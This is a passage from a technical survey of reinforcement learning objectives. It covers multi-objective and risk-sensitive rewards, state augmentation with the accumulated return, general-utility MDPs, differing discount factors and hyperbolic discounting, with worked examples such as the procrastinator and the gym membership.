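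The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. Suppose each person and the group as a whole have utility functions, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member's expected utility is the same in both. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In an MDP, the objectives correspond to the people and the trajectories to the outcomes. The result for MDPs needed its own proof because Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every lottery over them, whereas an MDP can have infinitely many trajectories and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries.

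The example of a courier who can make only one trip shows why many natural rules fail. Going north earns 1 on the first objective, going south earns 1 on the second, and staying home earns nothing on either.

A worst-case goal ranks policies by the lowest of their expected returns. If the courier goes north with probability $p$ and south otherwise, the expected returns are $p$ and $1-p$, so $p=\tfrac12$ is best. A weighted sum $w_1p+w_2(1-p)$ is linear in $p$, so $p=\tfrac12$ can't be better than both $p=0$ and $p=1$. A weighted sum works if one objective always has the lowest return, since the others never matter.

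Under a lexicographic goal that puts the first objective ahead, a 0.501 chance of going north and a 0.499 chance of staying at home is better than an even chance of going north or south. If the second objective has a weight of 1, a weighted sum gives the same ranking only when the first objective's weight is above 500. If the 0.501 is changed to 0.50001, the weight must be above 50,000, and no finite weight is enough for every such comparison.

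A threshold goal might only require the courier to go north with probability at least 0.5. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 are equally good under this goal, and both are better than 0.4. If the courier otherwise goes south, a probability-weighted sum of rewards can rank 0.6 and 0.9 equally only if north and south have the same reward. Every probability is then equally good, so the sum can't express the threshold goal. It also can't express the goals of constrained MDPs, except in special cases.

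If only the best policy has to match, a Markovian reward can capture the lexicographic goal. In any finite MDP, a large enough weight on the first objective makes exactly the lexicographically best policies optimal. For the courier, any weight above 1 is enough. A Markovian reward still can't capture the worst-case goal, because no such reward makes a random policy the only optimal one.

A worst-case goal may require memory if every run has to be balanced, because the agent's best choice can then depend on how much of each reward it has already received. Skalse and Abate suggest this reason for memory, but their definition compares expected returns. A stationary policy that randomises can match the expected visit counts of any history-dependent policy, so memory isn't needed under that definition.

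### Risk

Many people would prefer a sure \$900,000 to an even chance of \$2,000,000, although the gamble pays more on average. Economists usually model this with a concave utility function $f$, such as a logarithm, which gives each extra dollar less value than the one before. An agent with this utility function and return $G$ maximises $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$ rather than $\mathbb{E}[G]$.

Skalse and Abate prove that, if $\gamma\ge0.5$, no second Markovian reward has a return equal to $f(G)$ when $f$ is one of the standard risk-averse utilities. If two Markovian rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same way, their returns must satisfy $G_2=bG_1+a$ with $b>0$. Such a transformation changes only the unit and zero point of the return, so it does not make an agent more cautious.

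Suppose three transitions $x$, $z$ and $y$ have rewards 0, 1 and 4. With $\gamma\ge0.5$, a sequence of $x$ and $y$ can divide the total discounted weight between them in any proportion. A sequence that gives $y$ a quarter of the weight has the same return as one that repeats $z$ forever. A new reward function preserves this tie only if the reward for $z$ is a quarter of the way from that for $x$ to that for $y$. Taking the square root of each reward gives 0, 1 and 2, which puts $z$ halfway and changes the ranking.

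The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including ones that cannot occur in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state determines how much reward the agent has already received, and a designer can choose rewards that produce any function of the return. But the designer must know the tree in detail, and the same rewards may produce different behaviour in another environment.

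When the goal penalizes variance, the best choice can depend on past earnings. For example, an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and can then accept or decline another payment of 1. Its score is its mean undiscounted total minus three times the variance of that total.

| Policy | Total if first payment is 0 | Total if it is 1 | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
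| Always decline | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Accept only after 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accept only after 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The best policy accepts the second payment only if the first was 0. An agent that doesn't remember the first payment can score at most 0.75, even if it randomises. Turning down free money is peculiar to the variance penalty, which penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. The best policy is dynamically inconsistent. After a first payment of 1, no uncertainty remains, so an agent that recalculated its score from that point would accept the second payment.

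### Adding the accumulated return to the state

The agent can solve such problems by keeping track of its total so far. In a task without discounting, let $g$ be that total and replace each reward $r$ with

$$r'=f(g+r)-f(g)$$

These differences add up to $f(G)$, apart from a constant. The new reward is Markovian in the pair $(s,g)$, so ordinary methods apply. It is a special case of the perfect-memory reward that follows from the four classical axioms, with one number in place of the whole history.

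The variance penalty requires one more step because variance depends on the mean of all possible totals. For any random total $G$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G]-3\,\mathrm{Var}(G)=\max_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[G-3(G-c)^2\big]$$

For each target $c$, the right-hand side is an ordinary expected utility. The agent solves the problem for each target and keeps the best result. With $c=1$, after a first payment of 0, accepting has utility 1 and declining has utility −3. After a first payment of 1, accepting has utility −1 and declining has utility 1. The agent therefore accepts after a payment of 0 and declines after a payment of 1, which is the best policy in the table.

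Tail-risk measures work in a similar way. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_{\eta}\Big(\eta-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-G,0)\big]\Big)$$

If a policy earns 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, half of the worst 20% of cases earn 0 and half earn 10, so its CVaR at level 0.2 is their average, 5. For a fixed threshold $\eta$, the agent has to minimise its expected shortfall below $\eta$, and the only part of the past that matters is the return accumulated so far. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same two-stage approach for a wider class of risk measures.

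Discounting complicates the bookkeeping because a reward of 1 counts for less later on. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott proposed rescaling the tracked amount at every step:

$$c_{t+1}=\frac{c_t+r_t}{\gamma}$$

The designer can choose the starting amount $c_0$, for example as minus the target. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call $c_t$ the agent's "stock" and study which goals it makes solvable without any other memory. Their method stores the whole probability distribution of future returns for each state and stock, rather than a single expected value. The utility function must rank gambles in the same way when every outcome is multiplied by $\gamma$, and their guarantee for endless tasks also requires that small changes in the return have proportionately small effects on utility. The results for some common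 goals, where $x$ is the return minus a target, are:

| Goal | Utility | Discounted task of limited length | Endless discounted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the target | $-\lvert x\rvert$ | Solvable | Solvable |
| Limit tail risk | $\min(x,0)$ | Solvable | Solvable |
| Maximise the chance of beating the target | 1 if $x>0$ | Solvable | No guarantee |
| Minimise the squared distance | $-x^2$ | Solvable | No guarantee |
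| Beat the target by a margin $m>0$ | 1 if $x>m$ | No guarantee | No guarantee |

In a task of limited length, an agent that also has a clock can maximise any expected utility, because it can undo the rescaling. In an endless task, an agent that aims to beat a target can procrastinate. Suppose it can wait, which earns 0, or finish, which earns 1, and its goal is to end with more than 0. Waiting one more step never reduces its chance of success, so a policy that looks optimal at every step may wait forever.

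Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a neural network on this principle to play the video game Pong. They could make a single trained agent aim for different final scores by changing the starting stock.

The accumulated return can take a continuous range of values, so even a small MDP becomes an infinite one. The original form of the method for CVaR also gives no reward until the end. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, show that in an endless task its update rule has only one bounded solution, which is zero everywhere and therefore useless for choosing actions. They instead reward each step for how much it reduces the shortfall $\max(-z,0)$, where $z$ is the tracked amount:

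$$\tilde r=\max(-z,0)-\max(-(r+z),0)$$

This equals $\gamma\Phi(z')-\Phi(z)$ with $\Phi(z)=-\max(-z,0)$, the same form as the "bread crumbs" in the first section. This reward gives the agent feedback at every step and keeps the values bounded. Muni and colleagues then round $z$ to a grid and prove limits on the resulting error. A single run finds policies for every risk level, but a finer grid requires more computation.

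Some methods avoid tracking the return by applying a risk measure at each step. According to Muni and colleagues, this may not control the tail of the total return and often makes agents too cautious. Another method tracks a changing risk level instead of the return. Muni and colleagues report that it can miss the optimal policy, a problem that *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines in detail. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) tracks the accumulated return, using rewards inferred from people's judgements, some of which may be corrupted.

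### When only the best reward counts

For a search that matters only for its best result, the return is the largest single reward. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which replacing the sum in the Bellman equation with a maximum leads to the wrong choice. The agent first receives 6 and then chooses between a gamble that yields 12 or 0 and another that yields 9 or 7, each with even odds. The expected best reward is $(12+6)/2=9$ for the first gamble and $(9+7)/2=8$ for the second, so the first is better. The altered equation averages the second reward before comparing it with 6, so it gives $\max(6,6)=6$ and $\max(6,8)=8$ and picks the second gamble.

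The agent needs to remember its record so far, $h$. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, then replace each reward with the amount by which it beats the record:

$$r'=\max(0,\,r-h)$$

With a record of 6, the first gamble adds 6 or 0, for an average of 3, and the second adds 3 or 1, for an average of 2. Adding the record gives the correct totals, 9 and 8. Veviurko and colleagues prove that a discounted version also has a proper Bellman equation, with the record divided by $\gamma$ at each step.

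Maximising the largest single reward instead of the sum can make learning easier when the agent seldom reaches the goal. In a five-state corridor, Veviurko and colleagues randomly left out up to 90 per cent of the updates for moves into the goal. An agent that maximised its largest reward learned the right policy considerably faster than one that maximised the sum, probably because its learning target at the goal is the reward there, which doesn't keep changing. The drawback is that this objective counts only the largest reward and ignores any penalties along the way.

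Nägele and colleagues extend the method to any function of the rewards by rewarding the agent for each change in the function's value. The memory needed depends on the function. A product of rewards requires storing one number. The Sharpe ratio, an investment measure that divides the average gain by its standard deviation, requires three: the average gain, the average squared gain and the number of steps. Some functions require the full list of past rewards.

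They tested the method on a simulated spacecraft that had to land while keeping its top speed low. Penalising the top speed gave a better trade-off than the usual substitute, a penalty on squared speed at every step. In a stock-trading test, training on the exact Sharpe ratio instead of a common approximation raised the ratio from 10.51 to 13.33 on the training years. On later years the results were 0.51 and 0.53, so the more exact goal had mainly helped the agent fit old data.

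### Goals about how often things happen

If a robot must divide its time evenly between places, its goal depends on how often it visits each one. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. With an ordinary reward, the expected return is a linear function of these shares. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study policies that minimise a convex function $f(d_\pi)$, such as the squared distance from an expert's visit frequencies. Some of these goals have no equivalent fixed Markovian reward. For example, visiting every state equally often can require a random policy.

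Their solution uses a sequence of rewards. In round $k$, the agent learns a policy for the reward

$$r_k(s,a)=-\frac{\partial f}{\partial d(s,a)}\big(\bar d_{k-1}\big)$$

where $\bar d_{k-1}$ is the average of the visit frequencies in earlier rounds. Places that the agent has visited too often become less rewarding, and neglected ones become more so.

Suppose the agent in the delivery problem should turn left on half of its visits to the junction. Let $x$ be the share of left turns and $f=(x-\tfrac12)^2$. If the first policy always turns left, the average share is 1, and the next reward for turning left is $1-2x=-1$. The second policy therefore always turns right, which brings the average to $\tfrac12$. If the agent turns left whenever left and right are tied, 51 of the first 101 policies turn left and the average is about 0.505.

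Zahavy and colleagues describe this as a game between the agent and an opponent who sets the rewards. With suitable algorithms for both, the gap between $f(\bar d_K)$ and the best possible value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds. The designer can use any standard learning algorithm, but the agent has to solve a new problem in each round. The guarantee covers only the average frequencies. In the example, every individual policy is as bad as possible, so the designer has to convert the average frequencies into a single policy that turns left about half the time.

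*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) replaces tables with approximate value functions, which can handle larger problems, but its guarantee is still for a mixture of policies. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case where the designer is uncertain about $f$.

An agent with the right average may still behave badly in a particular run. A robot that turns left or right at random will make its first four turns in the same direction one time in eight, while one that alternates never will. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) therefore minimise the expected value of $f$ for a single run. They prove that history-dependent policies can do strictly better than policies that depend only on the state and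 the time.

The difference can be large. Suppose an agent decides whether to collect each of two items, worth 3 and 5, and its total should be as close as possible to 4. If it collects each with probability ½, its expected total is exactly 4, but no selection of the items adds up to 4. With many items, finding a selection that adds up to a given total is a well-known hard problem. Santos and colleagues use it to prove that the single-run problem is NP-hard even when $f$ is smooth and convex.

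Adding the visit frequencies so far to the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP, but the number of states grows very quickly. With $\gamma=0.9$, each set of running frequencies corresponds to exactly one history. Santos and colleagues avoid listing all the states by using tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current state before each action. With 4,000 simulations per step, tree search did better than the best policy for expected frequencies in eight of nine tests and about equally well in the ninth. The method needs a simulator of the environment.

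### What the agent could have done

An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" requires that the agent could return, even if it never does. Whether it could depends on which moves the environment allows, so the same trajectory can deserve different rewards in different environments. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and write the reward as $R(s,a,P)$, where $P$ is the environment's transition function.

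In a known environment, a modal task is easy to express, because the designer can list every state from which the agent cannot return and penalise entering it. But if the reward's dependence on $P$ ever affects how policies rank, no ordinary reward works in every environment. The list is therefore of limited use, since designers often turn to reinforcement learning when they don't know the environment in detail. A modal instruction may also be safer than a list of forbidden outcomes. If a simulator underestimates some danger, an agent trained to avoid risky positions has a larger safety margin than one trained only to avoid accidents.

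Skalse and Abate outline a way to learn such tasks but don't test it. The agent learns a separate value function $V_1$ for returning to the start and uses it to adjust the reward for its main task. One suggestion is to multiply the main reward by $\tanh(V_1(s'))$, which is zero if the agent can't return from $s'$. This works only if the main reward isn't negative. If every step gives a reward of $-1$, multiplying by zero removes this penalty, which gives the agent an incentive to get stuck. The agent's reward also changes during training as its estimate of $V_1$ improves.

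### Is a single number enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They argued that a single numerical reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that methods for special cases such as multiple objectives usually don't generalise.

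In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that an intelligent agent needs several separate rewards. They point out that maximising a weighted sum of rewards never selects some compromises. Suppose three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5 and the compromise scores 4, so no weighting selects the compromise. However, a coin flip between the extreme policies has expected returns of (5, 5), which is better than the compromise on both objectives. The compromise is therefore valuable only if the agent can't randomise or if the designer needs each run to be balanced.

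The two sides also mean different things by "a single reward". Silver and colleagues describe reward as a number the agent observes and don't require it to be a fixed function of a small state. If the number can depend on accumulated return, it can represent a risk-averse utility, which a Markovian reward on the original states cannot. But no numerical reward, even one that depends on history, can reproduce a full lexicographic ranking or a worst-case ranking of expected returns.

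Vamplew and colleagues also reject the claim that a single reward is the general case, since a single reward is a list of rewards with only one entry. This is correct, but a list doesn't determine what the agent should do until the designer specifies how to trade off its entries. Their argument about changing goals is stronger. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when the trade-off changes, while one that has only seen the total can't tell which part of it came from which objective.

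The biological evidence is less decisive. Animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, and the body monitors even salt intake through several signals. Vamplew and colleagues conclude from this that no single signal could combine drives that operate on such different timescales. The evidence shows that evolution produced many signals, but an agent with one suitably complex signal might still behave the same way.

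### Comparing the alternatives

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues) compares 17 ways to specify a goal. One method is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of methods.

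A non-linear function $f$ can be applied to the return $G$ before or after averaging over runs. Risk-averse utility applies it before, giving $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$, while a threshold on the expected return applies it after, giving $f(\mathbb{E}[G])$. Only the second form can assign equal value to all policies that follow a desired trajectory with probability at least 0.5. Under the first, if a trajectory is worth more than the alternatives, making it more likely always raises the average.

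Some of the more expressive methods are powerful because they allow unrealistic freedom in choosing functions or rewards. If $f$ can be any function, $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$ can express every goal that assigns a number to each trajectory. The proof chooses rewards that give every trajectory a different return, so $f$ can map each return to its trajectory's value. Similarly, combining several expected returns can express any numerical function of visit frequencies, but may require $|S|^2|A|$ separate rewards, or 400 for ten states and four actions.

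Five methods can each express some task that the other four cannot: reward machines, linear temporal logic, long-run average reward, rewards with a penalty or bonus based on how random the policy is, and a non-linear function of the expected return. For example, if an agent leaves a room with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, its chance of eventually leaving is 1 for any positive $\epsilon$ and 0 for $\epsilon=0$. Temporal logic can express this jump, but a reward machine with discounting can't, because its values change smoothly with the policy. However, a temporal-logic formula is either true or false of each trajectory, so it can't rank three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment. Long-run average reward ignores any difference that affects only the early steps.

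Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods are too hard to optimise in general, but they don't measure the difficulty. They also rank only stationary policies, so their comparison leaves out policies such as the best one in the variance example, which accepts the second payment only if the first was 0.

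## What if objectives discount the future at different rates?

A weighted sum of Markovian rewards is also a Markovian reward if all objectives share one discount factor, but often they don't. People feel most of the pleasure of a day off right away, while the benefits of work come later, and two people who share a household robot may differ in patience. Formal models of current AI agents also allow for such differences. For example, *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each objective of a tool-using agent its own discount factor. Pitis (2023) shows that Markovian rewards with different discount factors generally can't be combined into one Markovian reward without violating some plausible condition of rational choice.

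### The procrastinator

Pitis's example is an agent that either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and the play objective has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 and the work objective has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent judges a plan by adding its values under the two objectives:

| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
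| Play for one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so if it makes a new plan, it plays again. An agent that replans every day ends up always playing, the plan with the lowest value of the four.

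No Markovian reward fixes this, because the problem has only one state. If a reward makes both playing today and working tomorrow optimal, both actions are always optimal and every plan is equally good.

### Why the discount factors must coincide

Pitis's impossibility theorem places these conditions on the objectives and on the preference that combines them:

- Rational choice: each objective satisfies the four classical axioms, and so does the combined preference.
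- Dynamic consistency: each objective ranks tomorrow's plans the same way today as it will tomorrow, and so does the combined preference.
- Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference.
- Generality: the method of combination works for any objectives that meet the first two conditions, and each objective can affect the result.

If the environment allows three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, then no combined preference over states and future policies meets all the conditions.

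To see why, suppose the agent takes some action today and then follows one of two plans. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences in value between these plans, as the two objectives judge them tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined difference tomorrow is $w_1D_1+w_2D_2$ for some fixed weights. Dynamic consistency implies that each difference today is tomorrow's difference times a discount factor. Today's reward cancels out because both plans begin with the same action. One can therefore calculate today's combined difference either by combining first and then discounting, or by discounting first and then combining:

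$$\gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1D_1+w_2D_2)=w_1\gamma_1D_1+w_2\gamma_2D_2$$

Here $\gamma_\Sigma$ is the discount factor of the combined preference. For two plans that have equal value under the first objective but not under the second, $D_1=0$ and the equation gives $\gamma_\Sigma=\gamma_2$. Swapping the roles of the objectives gives $\gamma_\Sigma=\gamma_1$. So $\gamma_1=\gamma_2$, which contradicts the condition that the objectives can be chosen freely.

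The Markov Reward Theorem lets the discount vary between transitions, but this doesn't help, because the objectives would still have to agree on the discount for each transition. A designer could impose one discount factor on everyone, but this would override people's own time preferences. Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct time preference that would justify overriding them.

### Weights that change with history

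The proof assumes that the weights stay the same over time. Pitis drops this assumption and lets the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor.

In the example, both weights start at 1. After one day of play, the weight of play is 0.5 and the weight of work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth $0.9\times3.00=2.70$. Playing once more and then working is worth $0.5\times0.5+0.9\times2.70=2.68$, so the agent now prefers to work, as it planned.

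The agent doesn't have to store its whole history. It can add one number $y_i$ per objective to the state and update it after each step:

$$y_i\leftarrow y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}$$

If $\gamma_\Sigma=0.9$, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play shrinks by a factor of 5/9 each day. A day of work always earns 0.3, while a day of play earns 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third, so play earns more than work only on the first day. When the discount factors are constant, as they are here, the weights depend only on how many days have passed, so it is enough to keep track of that number.

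The axioms determine the ratio between the weights but not $\gamma_\Sigma$. Pitis mentions setting it to the highest individual discount factor, or choosing it so that the weights always add up to 1. The choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$ doesn't change which plan is best after any given history, because it rescales the values of all plans equally, but it does affect comparisons between situations with different histories. Pitis regards the choice as a question about values and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

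Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study the sum of several people's discounted rewards directly. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them \$3 million a year. They can expand it once, which costs each of them \$1 million that year and raises each one's income to \$6 million a year afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The values in millions of dollars are:

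| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to, but their total is highest if they wait exactly two years. A stationary policy can't do this because its choice doesn't depend on how much time has passed. A stationary policy that expands with probability ¼ each year earns 13.67, which is more than either deterministic stationary policy earns but less than waiting two years.

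Bahmani and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. After finitely many steps, this policy optimizes the objective with the largest discount factor and uses the others only to break ties, because their weights shrink faster. An algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time unless two discount factors are extremely close. In one family of examples, the bound on how long the agent must keep counting steps is 762 for discount factors of 10/19 and 11/21, and 120,324 for 100/199 and 101/201. Deciding whether any stationary policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, so restricting the agent to stationary policies doesn't make the problem easier.

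### Hyperbolic discounting

Alice and Bob receive the same rewards, so their average discount for a reward $t$ years away is $\tfrac12\left[(2/3)^t+(1/3)^t\right]$. This gives weights of 1, 0.50, 0.28 and 0.17 for delays of zero to three years. Although Alice and Bob each discount exponentially, their average is not exponential, because the first year of delay halves a reward's value, while much later each extra year removes only about a third.

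The best-known non-exponential form is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight

$$d(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

for some positive constant $k$. With $k=1$, one step of delay halves the value of an immediate reward, but a reward nine steps away loses only a eleventh of its value if it is delayed by one more step. As Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out, many such functions are weighted mixtures of exponential ones. For $k=1$, the mixture gives equal weight to every discount factor between 0 and 1:

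$$\int_0^1\gamma^t\,d\gamma=\frac{1}{1+t}$$

Hyperbolic discounting can cause preference reversals. Many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but would take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow. With $k=1$ and time in days, the distant \$110 is worth \$3.44 and the distant \$100 is worth \$3.23, so the larger payment is better. Thirty days later, the \$110 is worth \$55 and the \$100 is worth \$100, so the smaller payment is better. Exponential discounting never produces such a reversal, because the ratio between the two values stays the same as the dates approach.

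One explanation for hyperbolic discounting is uncertainty about risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes a reward that may become unavailable at any time, with a constant but unknown probability. If the chance that the reward survives each step is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the chance that it is still available after $t$ steps is $1/(1+t)$. This doesn't justify the preference reversal, because an agent that starts again with the original discount ignores what it has learned about the risk. If the reward is still available after thirty days, the risk is probably low, and the agent should be more willing to wait.

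### Naive, committed and sophisticated agents

When preferences change in this way, it is no longer clear what an optimal policy is. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later 30. At either of the first two steps, the agent can instead go home for a reward of 0. It discounts hyperbolically with $k=1$.

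Before buying, the full plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$, so it is better than going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home is better. Three kinds of agent respond differently:

| Agent | How it chooses | What it does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Makes the best plan at each step, assuming it will follow it | Buys, then goes home | −1 |
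| Committed | Makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it | Buys and exercises | 1 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and does the best it can given them | Goes home at once | 0 |

The economist Robert Strotz described these strategies in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), where he explained several ordinary habits as attempts at commitment. People join savings clubs that pay little interest, and Strotz chose to spread his nine-month salary over twelve months even though he could have earned interest on the money.

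A naive agent can do extremely badly. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, consider the earlier game, where stopping at step $n$ earns $n/(n+1)$, but with an agent that counts only its rewards at the current step and the next. This agent always plans to stop at the next step, so it never stops and earns nothing.

A sophisticated agent treats its future selves as other players. It looks for an equilibrium, a policy from which no self would want to deviate alone. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists under mild conditions, but there may be several. The stopping game has two equilibria. Stopping at every odd step earns ½, and stopping at every even step earns ⅔. According to *Me, myself and I* (2020), Vieille and Weibull found that infinite-horizon problems with non-exponential discounting typically have several solutions with different payoffs.

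Foresight alone isn't enough to stop the agent from procrastinating either. If it expects to play every day from tomorrow whatever it does today, playing is better today too, so always playing is an equilibrium, worth 1.00. Another equilibrium is to work as long as it has never played, and to play forever once it has. Playing even once would then reduce the total from 3.00 to 1.00, so the agent keeps working.

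These differences matter when inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate study versions of the three agents that usually, but not always, choose the best action. They prove that even unlimited observations of such an agent don't generally provide enough information about its reward to predict what it would do with a different discount function. In nearly every environment, if two discount functions discount a one-step delay differently, two reward functions can produce identical behaviour under one and different behaviour under the other.

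### Calendar time and restarted discounts

Strotz distinguishes two reasons for how much weight to give a future pleasure. He might give champagne next September 26 a certain weight because of how far away that date is, or because it is his birthday. Only the weight based on distance changes as the day approaches.

Lattimore and Hutter give the exact condition for dynamic consistency. Let $d_k(t)$ be the weight that the agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. Its plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

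$$d_k(t)=\alpha_k\,d_1(t)\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

The agent may rescale all its future weights, but it must keep their ratios fixed. If a ratio changed, the agent could prefer one of two rewards due at different times, then switch to the other while it waited.

Strotz showed that if the weight depends only on distance, so that $d_k(t)=d(t-k)$, only exponential discounting is consistent, meaning that every extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. Weights that depend on the calendar can also be consistent, as when an agent cares about rewards only until a fixed date. An agent that always looks two steps ahead is inconsistent. Small violations do little harm, since Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, judged by the initial weights, is limited by how much the weights change from step to step.

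An agent can therefore use a hyperbolic discount consistently if it measures all delays from the original starting time. Its best values satisfy

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big(R(s,a)+\frac{d(t+1)}{d(t)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big)$$

The discount factor in this equation depends on $t$, so the agent needs a clock. At the gym, one step after the start, the factor is $(1/3)/(1/2)=2/3$. Exercising is worth $-16+\tfrac23\times30=4$, so the agent exercises. An agent that restarts its discount uses a factor of ½ instead, values exercising at −1 and goes home. It doesn't need a clock, but its objective changes at every step. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) describes exponential discounting as the case where two separate properties both hold: the discounts for successive periods multiply together, and the discount depends only on the length of the delay. Hyperbolic discounting has the first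 property in its calendar version and the second in its restarted version.

The difference can also affect how well an agent learns. In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues trained agents to predict returns under several exponential discounts and combined the predictions into a hyperbolic one, restarting the discount at each decision. Moghimi and colleagues instead shift the weights of the exponential discounts as time passes, much as Pitis does with objectives. On 50 Atari games, their agent did better than one that restarts the discount in 39, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. An agent that restarted the discount but was also given the time still did considerably worse than theirs, so access to the time alone doesn't explain the gain. Moghimi and colleagues trained each agent for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, with three runs per game.

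In an endless task, hyperbolic discount weights have no finite sum, so even a small steady reward has infinite value. Moghimi and colleagues deal with this by capping the one-step discount factor at a value below 1, which eventually makes the discounting exponential.

### How much power should the first moment have?

Pitis recommends consistency, as do Lattimore and Hutter, because an inconsistent agent can end up worse off by its own standards. In the procrastinator example, the committed plan gives the first day's self 3.20 and every later self 3.00, each judging from its own day with equal weights. If the agent replans daily, every self gets only 1.00.

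Strotz thought people could abandon their earlier plans without being irrational. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in someone whose present and past wishes conflict, as long as that person takes the conflict into account. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and thought favouring one of them was like favouring one member of a family. He suggested as a compromise that people may bind themselves, but only from a couple of years ahead. He trusted people to divide resources sensibly between distant dates and worried mainly about choices involving immediate pleasure.

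Pitis also sees a problem with his own axiom, because dynamic consistency requires the agent to keep acting on the preferences it had at the first moment. In the procrastination example, the weight of play relative to work shrinks so fast that after fifty days, a day of play would need a reward of more than a trillion to beat a day of work worth 0.3. The agent would then turn down almost any pleasure because, at the start, it cared little about pleasures fifty days away.

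A weighted sum that gives every moment's self a positive weight doesn't solve this, because if there are infinitely many moments and their values are bounded, a finite number of early ones still determine almost everything. Pitis also considers choosing the stationary policy with the best long-run average value. This treats all moments alike, but it makes the procrastinator always work, even though one day of play at the start would benefit the first self and harm nobody.

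His compromise is "historical discounting", which gradually reduces the influence of past preferences. After each step, the agent mixes the updated weight with the current self's own weight $w_i$:

$$y_i\leftarrow\eta\,y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}+(1-\eta)\,w_i$$

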